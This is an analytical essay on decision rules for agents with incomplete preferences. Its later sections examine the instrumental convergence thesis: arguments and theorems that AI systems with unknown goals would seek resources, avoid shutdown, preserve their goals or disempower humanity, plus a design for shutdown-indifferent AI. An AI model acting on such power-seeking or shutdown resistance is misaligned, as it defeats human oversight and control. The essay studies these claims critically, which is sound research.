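Bradley and Steele disagree on one point with Seidenfeld, who also favours step-by-step choice. They argue that some remarks in his 2004 article overlook that the committee as a whole, rather than any single member, controls the later choices.

In the grant case, this would decide whether accepting is required. If the agent may evaluate the grant with u₁ on the assumption that it will also use u₁ to choose the project, and likewise with u₂, accepting is worth 4 on each function. Declining is worth 2, so accepting is again required. If each evaluation must allow for any later choice the rule permits, accepting is permitted but not required.

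There is some reason for evaluating the first step by each function as if that function will also guide the later ones. The committee is a metaphor, and the institute that accepts the money will also spend it. If it accepts because of what the grant is worth on u₁, it can run the trial for the same reason, and nobody will stop it. Levi's principle, that a choice should be best by some standard the agent has not ruled out, also seems to apply equally well to the whole course of action and to its separate steps.

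But an institute that can follow u₁ throughout can't assume that it will. E-admissibility requires some function to support each choice, but it needn't be the same function each time. The rule therefore permits an institute to accept the grant with the trial in mind and then turn to basic theory. If the institute predicts its own conduct from the rule alone, it has to allow for that switch. Bradley and Steele are therefore right about prediction, and an institute that wants to rely on running the trial needs some further reason to think it will do so.

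### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen offered such a reason in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and then carries it out because it has adopted it, even at points where it would otherwise have chosen differently. It does this without a contract or physical restraint to bind it. If rational agents can do this, the conclusions about choosing whole plans apply to them after all.

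The argument for resolve is that it leads to better results. A resolute maximin institute can keep the survey as a fallback, toss the coin, and run whichever project the coin selects. It gets 2.5 on both utility functions, whereas an institute that chooses one step at a time gets 2, or gives up something to have the fallback removed. In the urn example, a resolute agent accepts the evidence, bets regardless of the answer, and keeps the fee.

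Suppose the coin selects the trial. The plan was attractive because the toss balanced the two utility functions, but that balance is gone once the coin has landed. Maximin now ranks the trial below the survey, so an institute that follows maximin must go against its rule to carry out the plan. McClennen's supporters answer that an agent unable to do this will predictably do worse by its own standards. Their critics reply that this is a reason to wish one were resolute, or to arrange a binding contract, but that it does not make the survey a worse option now.

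The difficulty largely disappears under E-admissibility. Kikuti and colleagues note that every part of an E-admissible plan is still E-admissible when the agent reaches it. If a plan is best overall on some function, each later choice in it is also best on that function when the time comes. (They assume that every event the agent might learn has a positive probability on every function.) An institute that accepted the grant in order to run the trial will still be permitted to run it when the money arrives. It may have to keep to the trial when another option is also permitted, but that is much easier than choosing an option its rule excludes. The same is true under maximality, because replacing part of a plan with something better on every function would improve the whole plan on every function.

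Incomplete preferences therefore let an agent stick to a plan in a way that a complete ranking such as maximin's does not. When the admissible set leaves a choice open, a plan can settle it, as a promise or a coin toss could. The agent only needs to see no point in abandoning a project halfway through for another that it does not rank against the first. An institute with this attitude can realistically decide by comparing complete plans, and E-admissibility again requires it to take the grant.

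Comparing whole plans takes more work than choosing one step at a time, because the number of plans grows quickly with the number of later choices. In Kikuti and colleagues' small example, there are twelve plans when the probabilities are definite, and working backwards reduces them to four. They use step-by-step methods throughout because listing every plan becomes impractical in larger problems. Also, neither E-admissibility nor maximality requires an agent to keep to its plan. An agent that does not may drift from one permitted option to another, and the arguments about money pumps start from that possibility.

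## Whether avoiding exploitation rules out the permissive rules

An agent that switches from one permitted option to another can end up with less than it started with, and a trading partner could arrange the offers so that it does. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. Some of them conclude that a rational agent must have complete preferences, in which case the permissive rules would not apply to any rational agent.

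### Losing a resource through two permitted trades

Suppose the institute owns an endowment of $1 million (r), worth 3 on u₁ and 2 on u₂. A collector offers to swap it for a historic archive (s), worth (2, 3). Later the collector offers to buy the archive back for $990,000 (r⁻), worth (2.9, 1.9).

The endowment and the archive are unranked, so maximality permits the first trade. The archive and the $990,000 are also unranked, so maximality permits the second. An institute that makes both trades loses $10,000 and is worse off on both utility functions. E-admissibility permits the same trades, since each is a choice between two options.

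Neither rule requires the institute to trade. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes forcing money pumps, in which an agent's preferences require it to accept a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, in which they only permit it. Petersen proves that under certainty an agent can avoid forcing pumps without foresight, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Unanimity across a set of utility functions cannot produce such a cycle.

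One defence of the permissive rules is that permitting a loss, unlike requiring one, is not a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew (2025) lists this among the standard replies in *Choosing from a point of view* and traces it to Seidenfeld. It defends the rules against the charge of inconsistency, but does little to help an institute that owns the archive and has to answer the collector.

Comparing whole plans at the outset solves the problem for maximality and E-admissibility, since ending with $990,000 is worse on both functions than never trading. Interval dominance still permits the losing plan, because that plan's highest value, 2.9, is above the other plans' lowest value, 2. Looking ahead one step at a time does not solve the problem either. The institute expects to end with s or r⁻ if it makes the first trade, so on u₂ trading is worth between 1.9 and 3 and keeping the endowment is worth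 2. Neither act beats the other on u₂, so the first trade remains permitted, and so does the second.

Maximin blocks the loss because r⁻ has a lower minimum than s. Bewley's inertia blocks it by refusing the first trade. But suppose the collector would pay $1,010,000 for the archive. An institute that applied inertia to each trade separately would still refuse the first one, and so miss a sure gain of $10,000.

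### Rules that take past or future choices into account

The philosopher Elliott Thornley answers the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The institute turned down r when it took the archive, and r⁻ is worse than r, so it must refuse the second trade. It may still keep the archive, or sell it for $1 million or more.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, uses whole plans. For an agent with an admissible set U and transitive preferences, it permits a plan p at a given point if and only if

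(a) no plan still available has a higher value than p on every u in U, given what the agent now knows; and

(b) no plan available at the outset had a higher value than p on every u in U, given what the agent knew then.

At the outset, the institute can keep r, end with s or end with r⁻. Condition (b) excludes ending with r⁻ because keeping r is better on both functions. Once the institute has the archive, condition (a) alone would permit either keeping it or selling it for $990,000, but condition (b) still excludes the sale. The institute therefore ends with r or s, which its preferences still do not rank.

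Petersen proves that agents following this rule never end up with a plan worse than another they could have followed. If the agent looks ahead and re-plans at each point, the proof covers uncertainty only when the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A version that works backwards from the last choice removes that restriction.

Under both policies, what an agent may choose depends on its past. An institute that has always owned the archive may sell it for $990,000, while one that swapped an endowment for it may not, even though both now own the same thing and face the same offer. Someone who thinks that only future results should count will find this arbitrary. Petersen replies that condition (b) only breaks ties among plans the agent already finds acceptable, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences. This is a good reply for an agent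 with unranked options, since it has to choose somehow and its history is as good a basis as any.

### Protecting a resource and seeking more of it

Avoiding the loss of r is a much weaker demand than seeking more of it. In the grant case, the institute can decline the money and still follow Petersen's rule, because no single plan is better than the survey on both utility functions. If the foundation adds a bonus and leaves the survey available, the rule requires the institute to accept, as maximality does under plan choice.

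The rule can even require an agent to give up a resource without requiring it to get more. Suppose the institute knows from the start that the collector will pay $1,010,000 for the archive, an outcome worth (3.1, 2.1). The rule now excludes keeping the $1 million, because trading twice is better on both functions, so the institute must take the archive. But it may then keep the archive, which is still unranked against the larger sum, and end up with none of the money.

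A policy against exploitation can also forbid a later gain. Suppose the institute declines the free grant, and the foundation then offers it again at a cost of 0.1. The trial is now worth (3.9, 0.9). Thornley's policy forbids the trial because the institute has already turned down one worth (4, 1), and it forbids theory at the new price for the same reason. Maximality would permit either if the institute treated the second offer as a fresh choice.

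### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's objection to sets of probabilities concerns a missed gain instead of a loss. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, sets it out with two bets on a proposition h about which the agent knows nothing, so that every probability from 0 to 1 is admissible:

- Bet A loses 10 if h is true and wins 15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins 15 if h is true and loses 10 otherwise.

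Someone offers the agent bet A and then immediately offers bet B. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent that applies maximin to each bet separately must refuse both, since refusing is worth 0 and each bet has a lowest expected value of −10. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied the same way, permit the agent to refuse both. Elga argued that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities could avoid this kind of result, and that rational agents should therefore have definite probabilities.

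An agent using maximin can avoid this problem by looking ahead. After taking A, it would take B, because that turns a possible loss of 10 into a sure gain of 5. After refusing A, it would refuse B. It therefore takes A and then B. Bradley reports that Elga has conceded this point.

Several philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both bets. Under Rohan Sud's rule, an agent must avoid, if it can, any act that belongs to a sequence that is best under no admissible probability. Refusing A belongs to such a sequence and taking A does not, so the agent must take A. On Sarah Moss's view, the agent identifies with one probability function and chooses by it, switching only rarely. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats the set of admissible probabilities as a case of vagueness. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse A, and likewise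 for B, but it definitely may not refuse both.

Petersen's rule permits more here than Sud's. The agent may refuse A, but then it must take B, since refusing both is worse than taking both under every probability. If it has taken A, it may take or refuse B.

Bradley objects that the three new rules cannot accommodate the preference for known odds that leads many people to use sets of probabilities in the first place. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent makes two choices between bets that pay 1, each settled by a separate draw:

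| Choice | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | Red | Blue |
| Second draw | Not red | Not blue |

Many people would take the known odds both times. But the first choice is best only if the probability of blue is at most one third, and the second only if it is at least one third. So an agent that uses the same probability function throughout can make both choices only if it is indifferent both times, and a tiny bonus for betting on blue would then change its first choice.

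In the same example, preferring known odds can mean giving up expected value. The two bets with known odds have a total expected value of 1. So do the two with unknown odds, because whatever probability blue has, "not blue" has the rest. If each bet with unknown odds paid a bonus of 0.01, their total expected value would be 1.02 under every admissible probability, and maximality applied to whole plans would rule out choosing the two bets with known odds. No rule can both keep choosing the known odds despite such a bonus and always take gains that exist under every admissible probability. This is awkward for someone who adopted a set of probabilities to make sense of the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urns.

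### Committing before the offers arrive

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences face further pressure to become complete. They picture an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members can often all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes, and each such agreement makes the agent behave more as if its preferences were complete.

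The grant case can illustrate this. Suppose the foundation will offer a grant for the trial alone or a grant for basic theory alone, and each is equally likely. As before, the institute may decline either one if it considers that offer by itself. But it can also choose a policy before it knows which offer will come:

| Policy | Expected value on u₁ | Expected value on u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Decline either grant | 2 | 2 |
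| Accept either grant | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept only a trial grant | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accept only a theory grant | 1.5 | 3 |

Accepting either grant is better on both functions than declining either, so maximality rules out a policy of declining. Each of the other three policies is best for some weighting of u₁ and u₂. Accepting either grant is best when the weight on u₁ is between one third and two thirds, and the other two are best outside that range.

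The range of weights narrows as the number of possible offers grows. Suppose the institute may receive any of a large number of offers that lower u₂ by 1 and raise u₁ by different amounts. If its policy accepts an offer that raises u₁ by 1 and refuses an equally likely one that raises it by 2, the institute could reverse those two decisions and gain on u₁ without losing on u₂. A good policy must therefore have a cutoff, which sets an exchange rate between the two functions. Over a wide enough variety of offers, an agent with such a policy acts as if it had a single utility function. A classification of "permitted" then tends to give way to the one that function implies, which will usually be "required" or "forbidden".

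Thornley and Petersen have a practical reason to resist this conclusion. Thornley has proposed designing AI systems that lack preferences between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The proposal would be less likely to work if capable agents tended to form the missing preferences.

Petersen replies that choosing a plan does not complete an agent's preferences. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up. But the mule was free to go the other way, and its preferences have not changed. Petersen applies the same reasoning to policies for uncertain offers, since the agent chooses a policy from those that were permissible at the start.

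When an agent faces options it had never considered, its past choices can restrict it further. The institute that gave up its endowment for the archive must refuse an offer of $990,000 for the archive, so it acts as if it preferred the archive to that sum, although it ranks neither above the other. Petersen proves that this effect occurs only when new options appear, and that even then the agent can always choose freely between some options. The institute, for example, may still keep the archive or sell it for $1,010,000.

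These results show that an agent can avoid sure losses without acquiring complete preferences. They are a weaker reply to Wentworth and Lorell's point about conduct. In the table, Petersen's rule also forbids the policy of declining either grant. An observer who wants to know whether the institute will take the money may not care that it could have chosen a different policy.

The argument depends on how well the agent can predict its offers. If the institute can say only that the chance of a trial grant is between 0.2 and 0.8, accepting either grant is no longer better than declining in every case. If the chance is 0.2, accepting is worth 1.6 on u₁ and declining is worth 2, so maximality again permits a policy of declining. E-admissibility still forbids it, because at least one of the two grants is worth accepting for every weighting of u₁ and u₂.

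Randomness can also create a requirement when the agent will not choose again. Suppose a coin toss decides the contents of two envelopes. The first holds a slightly improved endowment if the coin lands heads and a slightly improved archive if it lands tails. The second holds the ordinary archive on heads and the ordinary endowment on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent does not rank the contents of one envelope against those of the other. Yet the first envelope gives the same chance of an endowment or an archive as the second, and its version of each is better. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the agent must therefore prefer the first. They reject the view that it need not do so because choosing the second will never get it something worse. Rules that compare expected utilities also favour the first envelope, since its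 expected utility is higher on every admissible function.

### Would a rule recommend itself?

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) generalises the question about policies. An agent that does not know which choice it will face uses its own decision rule to judge picking strategies, each of which selects one option from every menu that might come up. A rule undermines itself if it rejects the strategies that follow it. The idea is that a correct theory of rational choice could hardly imply that choosing by that theory is irrational.

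An agent with one probability function and one utility function passes this test, provided its choices do not affect the state of the world. Every strategy that maximises expected utility on each menu also has the highest expected utility of any strategy.

Γ-maximin can fail badly. Pettigrew and colleagues use an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will face one of two choices, each with a chance of one half:

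| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Known odds | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Unknown odds | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Second | Known odds | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | Unknown odds | 11 | 1 | 11 |

Γ-maximin requires taking the known odds in each choice. The strategy of always doing so is worth 5 on average whatever colour comes up, while always taking the unknown odds is worth 6. Γ-maximin therefore rules out the only strategy that complies with it in each choice. Unlike Elga's argument, this one needs only a single choice, so looking ahead to a later bet cannot solve the problem.

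E-admissibility does better, because an agent that chooses by the same admissible probability function on every menu follows the rule, and the rule also permits its overall strategy. But many other strategies also follow the rule on each menu. Suppose the agent may face either of two menus. The first offers £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20 if event X does not occur. The second offers £10 for sure or a bet that pays £20 if X occurs. One admissible probability for X is above one half and another is below it. E-admissibility permits both options on each menu, but it forbids the strategy of taking the sure £10 on both, because no admissible probability function makes that strategy best.

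Picking at random among permitted options can fail the test too. Pettigrew considers an agent that will be offered a £10 bet on a tennis player at a price it doesn't yet know. Suppose every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely, and the agent's probabilities that the player will win run from 0.4 to 0.6. At prices between £4 and £6, the agent may buy or refuse, and it decides by tossing a coin. It would do better to buy below £5 and refuse above that. The improvement is only about 5p on average, but it is the same under every probability in the set, so both E-admissibility and maximality rule out tossing the coin.

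For maximality, Pettigrew and colleagues need stronger assumptions. The agent must have definite probabilities for the choices it might face, and those choices must be varied enough that no probability function is likely to produce ties. Maximality then permits only strategies that almost certainly maximise expected utility under some single probability function. If the agent's views about its future choices are less definite, maximality can permit other strategies.

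An earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), reached the harsher conclusion that E-admissibility and maximality do not recommend themselves. The 2025 paper finds only that they reject some of the strategies that follow them. It also leaves open how far an agent that coordinates its choices differs from one that adopts a single probability function from the many its evidence allows. One difference is that the coordinating agent still regards the options it doesn't choose as unranked.

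Passing the test is weak evidence for a rule. A rule that permits everything passes, and the 2023 draft shows that plain maximin, used without any probabilities, can pass just because the worst possible menu is equally bad for every rule. A defender of maximality can also question why an agent should coordinate across choices when it will face only one of them. Before the agent knows which choice it will face, coordinating is better by every standard it accepts, so it has a reason to adopt a coordinated policy if it can. That reason does not make it irrational to decline a particular grant once it has been offered.

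The result can remove maximality's permission to decline resource gains. In the version of the grant case with uncertain weather, k is worth 2, and the better of a and b is worth at least 2.5 at any probability of a wet year. An agent that meets the conditions for maximality and chooses by some single probability function would therefore accept such grants rather than choose k. Its policy would match E-admissibility's verdict, even though maximality permits it to decline when it considers the grant alone.

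But coordination does not always favour gaining resources. If the institute's set includes u₃, the function that values independence from donors, a policy of accepting either specialised grant is worth (2.5, 2.5, 1) and a policy of declining both is worth (2, 2, 3). The institute can then coordinate perfectly by putting enough weight on u₃ and turning down every grant.

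## What can be predicted about agents whose goals are unknown

An institute that cares enough about independence from donors turns down every grant, so predicting its choices requires knowing something about its values. Writers on artificial agents often want to predict an agent's choices without knowing its values. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, they can, because many different final goals make the same means useful. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to make paperclips can both use money, computing power and information, and neither will make much progress if someone switches it off.

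Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives" and expects advanced AI systems to have them "unless explicitly counteracted". The chess-playing robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will try to acquire more of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known formulation in 2012. The thesis matters to writers on AI risk because developers may deploy a system without knowing what goals it has acquired. If most goals favour gaining power, the system may seek power over people whatever its goals turn out to be.

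### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries an agent can bring about from it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. In his simplest sense of power, one situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

To represent ignorance about goals, Tarsney imagines a random agent. It maximises the expected value of a single utility function, which comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

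- Symmetry: swapping the utilities of different outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- Regularity: every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some positive probability.
- Non-uniformity: the chance of a function that values all outcomes equally is zero.

If two options tie, the agent picks each with equal probability. Tarsney calls a goal strictly convergent if, under every distribution that meets the conditions, the random agent is more likely than not to choose an act that serves the goal over one that doesn't. The goal is absolutely convergent if the probability of that choice is 1, and weakly convergent if it is at least 1/2.

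His Proposition 1 states that power in this simplest sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The proof uses the fact that agents can randomise, which makes the available lotteries a convex set. For any lottery outside such a set, some utility function ranks it above everything inside, and so do all functions close enough to that one. By regularity, there is then a positive chance q that the agent's function strictly favours the larger set. Otherwise the two situations tie and the agent accepts the gain half the time. It therefore accepts with probability

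q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2,

which is more than one half.

A small example, not Tarsney's, shows how much this result depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose an agent can already bring about outcome A or outcome B, and a free gain would add outcome C. If no two outcomes have exactly the same utility, symmetry gives C a one-in-three chance of being the best, in which case the agent accepts the gain. Otherwise, accepting and declining are tied. An agent that breaks ties with a fair coin therefore accepts with probability 2/3, while one that always declines when tied accepts with probability 1/3.

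Proposition 2, which does not depend on ties, concerns gains that expand the set of lotteries in every direction, so that the old set lies in the interior of the new one. For an agent that can randomise, these are the all-round gains. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one would improve on the best lottery in the old set, and the larger set contains the improved lottery. The agent therefore accepts the gain with probability 1, so power of this kind is absolutely convergent.

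### Where comparisons of power run out

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither of the resulting situations includes everything the other offers. Tarsney tries a wider definition, under which one situation gives more power than another if its lotteries would include all of the other's after relabelling the outcomes. This makes more situations comparable but weakens the prediction.

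In his example, one act leads to a single lottery, with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, 1/3 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3. The other act leads to a choice between two lotteries. Both keep the 1/6 chance of outcome 3, but one gives outcome 2 a chance of 1/2 and the other gives it 2/3. The second act offers more power on the wider definition, but the random agent is equally likely to take either act, because it takes the first if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it has the opposite preference. If the relabelled lotteries lie inside the larger set without touching its boundary, the agent is again more likely than not to choose the larger set, though not certain to.

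Proposition 5 shows that no definition that ranks every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. A version of Tarsney's proof with four outcomes compares two situations. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. Its expected utility is 1 if the bad outcome is ruled out and 5/6 if one of the good outcomes is made more likely instead. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if one of the outcomes it values at 0 is ruled out and 1/2 if its favourite is made more likely. Distributions that satisfy Tarsney's conditions can make either type of agent almost certain, so an observer who knows nothing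 more about the agent can't say which situation it is more likely to choose.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few goals would make such power unattractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up a lot to get it. If AI systems instead have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out other things they want, the thesis may predict little about what they will do.

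He also considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. If this dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence may still hold, because someone who does not know an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

### Several utility functions instead of one

Tarsney's agents each maximise one utility function. The results below are derived by extending his definitions to agents with several, and do not appear in his paper.

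Proposition 2 also holds for E-admissibility under plan choice, which requires an all-round gain as long as no utility function in the set assigns the same utility to every outcome. If the set consists of finitely many functions of the kind Tarsney describes, the probability that any of them does so is zero.

However, the set may also contain weighted averages of these functions, and one of those averages may be indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, and each function gives each outcome a utility drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Subtracting a function's mean from its three values leaves three numbers that sum to zero, which can be drawn as an arrow from a fixed point in a plane. Some average of the functions is indifferent exactly when the arrows surround that point instead of all pointing to one side. With three functions, the chance of this is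 1/4, because each function is as likely as its reverse, and exactly two of the eight ways to reverse some, all or none of the arrows make them surround the point.

With N such functions and all their averages in the set, the probability that E-admissibility requires the gain is N/2ᴺ⁻¹, which is 75% for three functions, 50% for four and 2% for ten. The probability is higher when there are more outcomes. With ten outcomes, the gain is certain to be required for up to nine functions, and the probability falls to 50% only at eighteen. These figures assume that the functions are unrelated. If an agent is torn over a single question, like the one with two opposed views of a dam, E-admissibility may not require the gain even with only two functions.

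If the agent can randomise, maximality requires the gain in exactly the same cases, even when the set of utility functions leaves out their weighted averages. If no average assigns the same utility to every outcome, then any lottery available without the gain can be improved on every function by a small shift of probability. If some average does assign the same utility to every outcome, no lottery is better than another on every function, so maximality excludes nothing.

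Proposition 1 is weakened more. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the only case in which either rule requires the agent to accept is when C is best on every function, whether the agent chooses whole plans or one step at a time. With three independent functions, the chance of this is 1/27. In all other cases the agent may accept or decline. If it tosses a coin in those cases, its overall probability of accepting is 52%, compared with 67% for an agent with one function.

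The grant would give the institute absolute power over three outcomes, because it could then bring about the survey, the trial or basic theory for certain. Even so, maximality permits the institute to decline the grant if it cannot randomise, and E-admissibility permits this if the institute chooses one step at a time.

Tarsney's point that aversion to power is no more likely than attraction also has less force here, because E-admissibility permits an agent to decline power if just one of its utility functions includes a strong enough aversion to it, whatever the other functions favour. If each of five independent functions has a 10% chance of including such an aversion, there is a 41% chance that at least one does.

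### From what is permitted to what happens

When a rule permits both accepting and declining, an observer can't predict the agent's choice from the rule and the admissible set alone. The observer also needs a theory of how the agent picks among permitted acts. An agent with a single utility function has to pick in this way only when options tie, and a tiny bonus breaks a tie. If an agent has several functions that rank two options differently, they usually still do so after a small improvement to one option, so this agent may have to pick much more often.

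If the institute follows maximality, compares whole plans and cannot randomise between projects, all four of its plans are permitted. The table gives the chance that it accepts the free grant under several assumptions about how it picks among them.

| How the institute picks | Chance of accepting |
|---|---|
| Every permitted plan is equally likely | 75% |
| The same, but the trial could run at any of ten sites | 92% |
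| Accepting and declining are equally likely | 50% |
| It follows habit, having accepted nine of its last ten optional grants | 90% |
| It takes the default, and the money comes only if it applies | 0% |
| It takes the default, and the money comes unless it objects | 100% |

Picking evenly among plans favours the grant because three of the four plans begin with accepting it. Describing the trial as ten plans, one for each site, raises the probability of accepting without making the grant more valuable. Picking evenly between the two first acts removes this effect. An observer who predicts the institute's choice by assuming it picks evenly therefore has to know how the institute itself divides up its options.

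Habit can make an agent predictable even when its values do not. Suppose two institutes have the same two utility functions and each repeats its first choice. One accepted its first grant and the other declined. An observer can predict what both will do from their records, but can't tell them apart from their values alone. If the institutes instead follow a default, the prediction depends on which option the foundation's paperwork makes the default.

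A bonus of 0.1, with the survey still available, would raise every figure in the table to 100%. Under E-admissibility, the figures are all 100% even without a bonus, unless the institute chooses one step at a time. In that case, the observer again needs to know how the institute picks.

Tarsney's results can be recovered in full if an agent chooses one of its utility functions at random and follows it throughout. The agent behaves exactly like his random agent, provided that each function comes from a distribution that meets his conditions and the agent breaks ties evenly. E-admissibility permits this way of choosing but doesn't require it.

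### Gallow's three biases

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, also asks what an agent with random desires would do, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He calls the agent Sia and lets her have desires about complete histories of the world, including her own choices. She may therefore care whether she accepted the money, even if she finishes the same survey either way. Her desires for different histories are independent of each other, and no history is more desirable than another on average. So for any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

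When she has more than two options, she can still be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds three such biases:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that spreads its probability over many histories has an expected utility close to the average. An act with a predictable result is more often very good or very bad by her lights, and so is more often the best.
- She tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's example, she will get prize a if she changes her desires and can choose between a and b if she keeps them. Keeping them is better if either of two histories beats a third. If all three have the same distribution, the chance of that is 2/3.
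- She tends to make choices that lead to more choices. If she may take today's prize or wait for others, and can have only one, she will probably wait. With ten prizes the chance is 90%, since today's is the best only one time in ten.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that rationality requires the second tendency. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to any goal it still has. This argument does not affect Gallow's calculation, which compares the two futures by the desires Sia has before the change.

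The third bias bears most directly on resource gains. In the grant case, Sia has four plans that lead to four different histories, and three of them begin with accepting, so the best plan begins with accepting 75% of the time. An agent that has three independent functions of this kind, compares whole plans and cannot randomise is less often required to accept. The calculation in the table is not Gallow's, but it extends his assumptions to such an agent, whose set of functions excludes averages.

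| Plans that begin with accepting | One function: accepting required | Three functions, E-admissibility: required | Three functions, maximality: required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 42% | 28% |
| 99 | 99% | 97% | 86% |

A gain that opens up enough unrelated plans is very likely to be required even for an agent with several utility functions. But this depends heavily on the agent choosing a whole plan rather than one step at a time. If the agent with 99 new plans applies E-admissibility at each step, the probability that the gain is required falls from 97% to about 4%, because the agent may later pick the plan that is best on any one of its three functions, and that plan is likely to be mediocre on the other two.

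Gallow doubts that the biases support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. An agent biased towards having more choices may still risk its survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Far more plans begin with playing, so she will probably play. Eliminating humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on her. Their resistance would also leave a lot to chance. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

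A reader of an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* thought that, for an agent with a million time steps ahead of it, most random goals would favour gaining technology and resources early. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. More plans begin with these steps, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. The reader answered that comparing plans in pairs misses the point, because any two sequences of a million actions may be equally likely to be preferred even if nearly all the best sequences begin by improving technology. The reader also suggested a version of the case in which better technology makes each later action more powerful without making those actions more numerous or less predictable. Neither bias would apply there, but technology would still be useful for most goals.

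Other readers objected to the assumption that desires are independent, since an agent usually values similar histories similarly. If Sia hardly cares whether she finishes the survey with or without the foundation's money, accepting it is close to a free gain, and Tarsney's results are a better guide than Gallow's.

### Whether the theorems prove enough

Gallow also warns that the thesis can become trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful to have. But free birthday candles are useful too, and nobody concludes from this that AI systems will hoard them.

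Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but gives two reasons for thinking them informative. First, they cover several more specific claims. Survival is a gain in power, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is also a gain in power, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Second, the propositions imply that an agent may give something up for power or run risks to get it, and that every random agent will run some risk for an all-round gain.

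We can calculate how much risk the agent will accept when it faces three equally likely outcomes and could raise the probability of any one of them to 40%. Suppose the attempt has a chance p of bringing about the agent's worst outcome instead. The agent accepts any p below 1/21, about 5%, whatever its utility function. If it values only its favourite outcome, it accepts any p below 1/6. Under plan choice, E-admissibility also requires an agent with several utility functions to accept any p below 1/21, provided none of them is indifferent between all outcomes. The same does not hold for candles, which help with few goals and are not an all-round gain. But the example also shows that the implied risk can be small, and Proposition 2 does not guarantee a large one.

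Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. The weakest is that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe requires a third claim, that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

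He tests the existing theorems against the third claim, concentrating on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The paper's agents move between states and collect a reward in each. The theorems show that if one state offers more options than another, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the first as favour the second. An agent can't leave the state of being shut down, so most reassignments favour avoiding it.

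Thorstad raises three objections. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Second, the threat might be easy to remove, because designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The same theorems imply that most reassignments of rewards would then favour entering Dreamland. Third, if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, then counting states was already a poor guide to its behaviour. Picking uniformly among plans has the same weakness, as the example of the ten trial sites showed.

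Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and how it would act on reshuffled values may be irrelevant. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing many other crimes he could commit against her would mean that most reshufflings of his values favour a crime, but it would not make him any more likely to commit one. What matters is how an agent came to have its values, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning or training.

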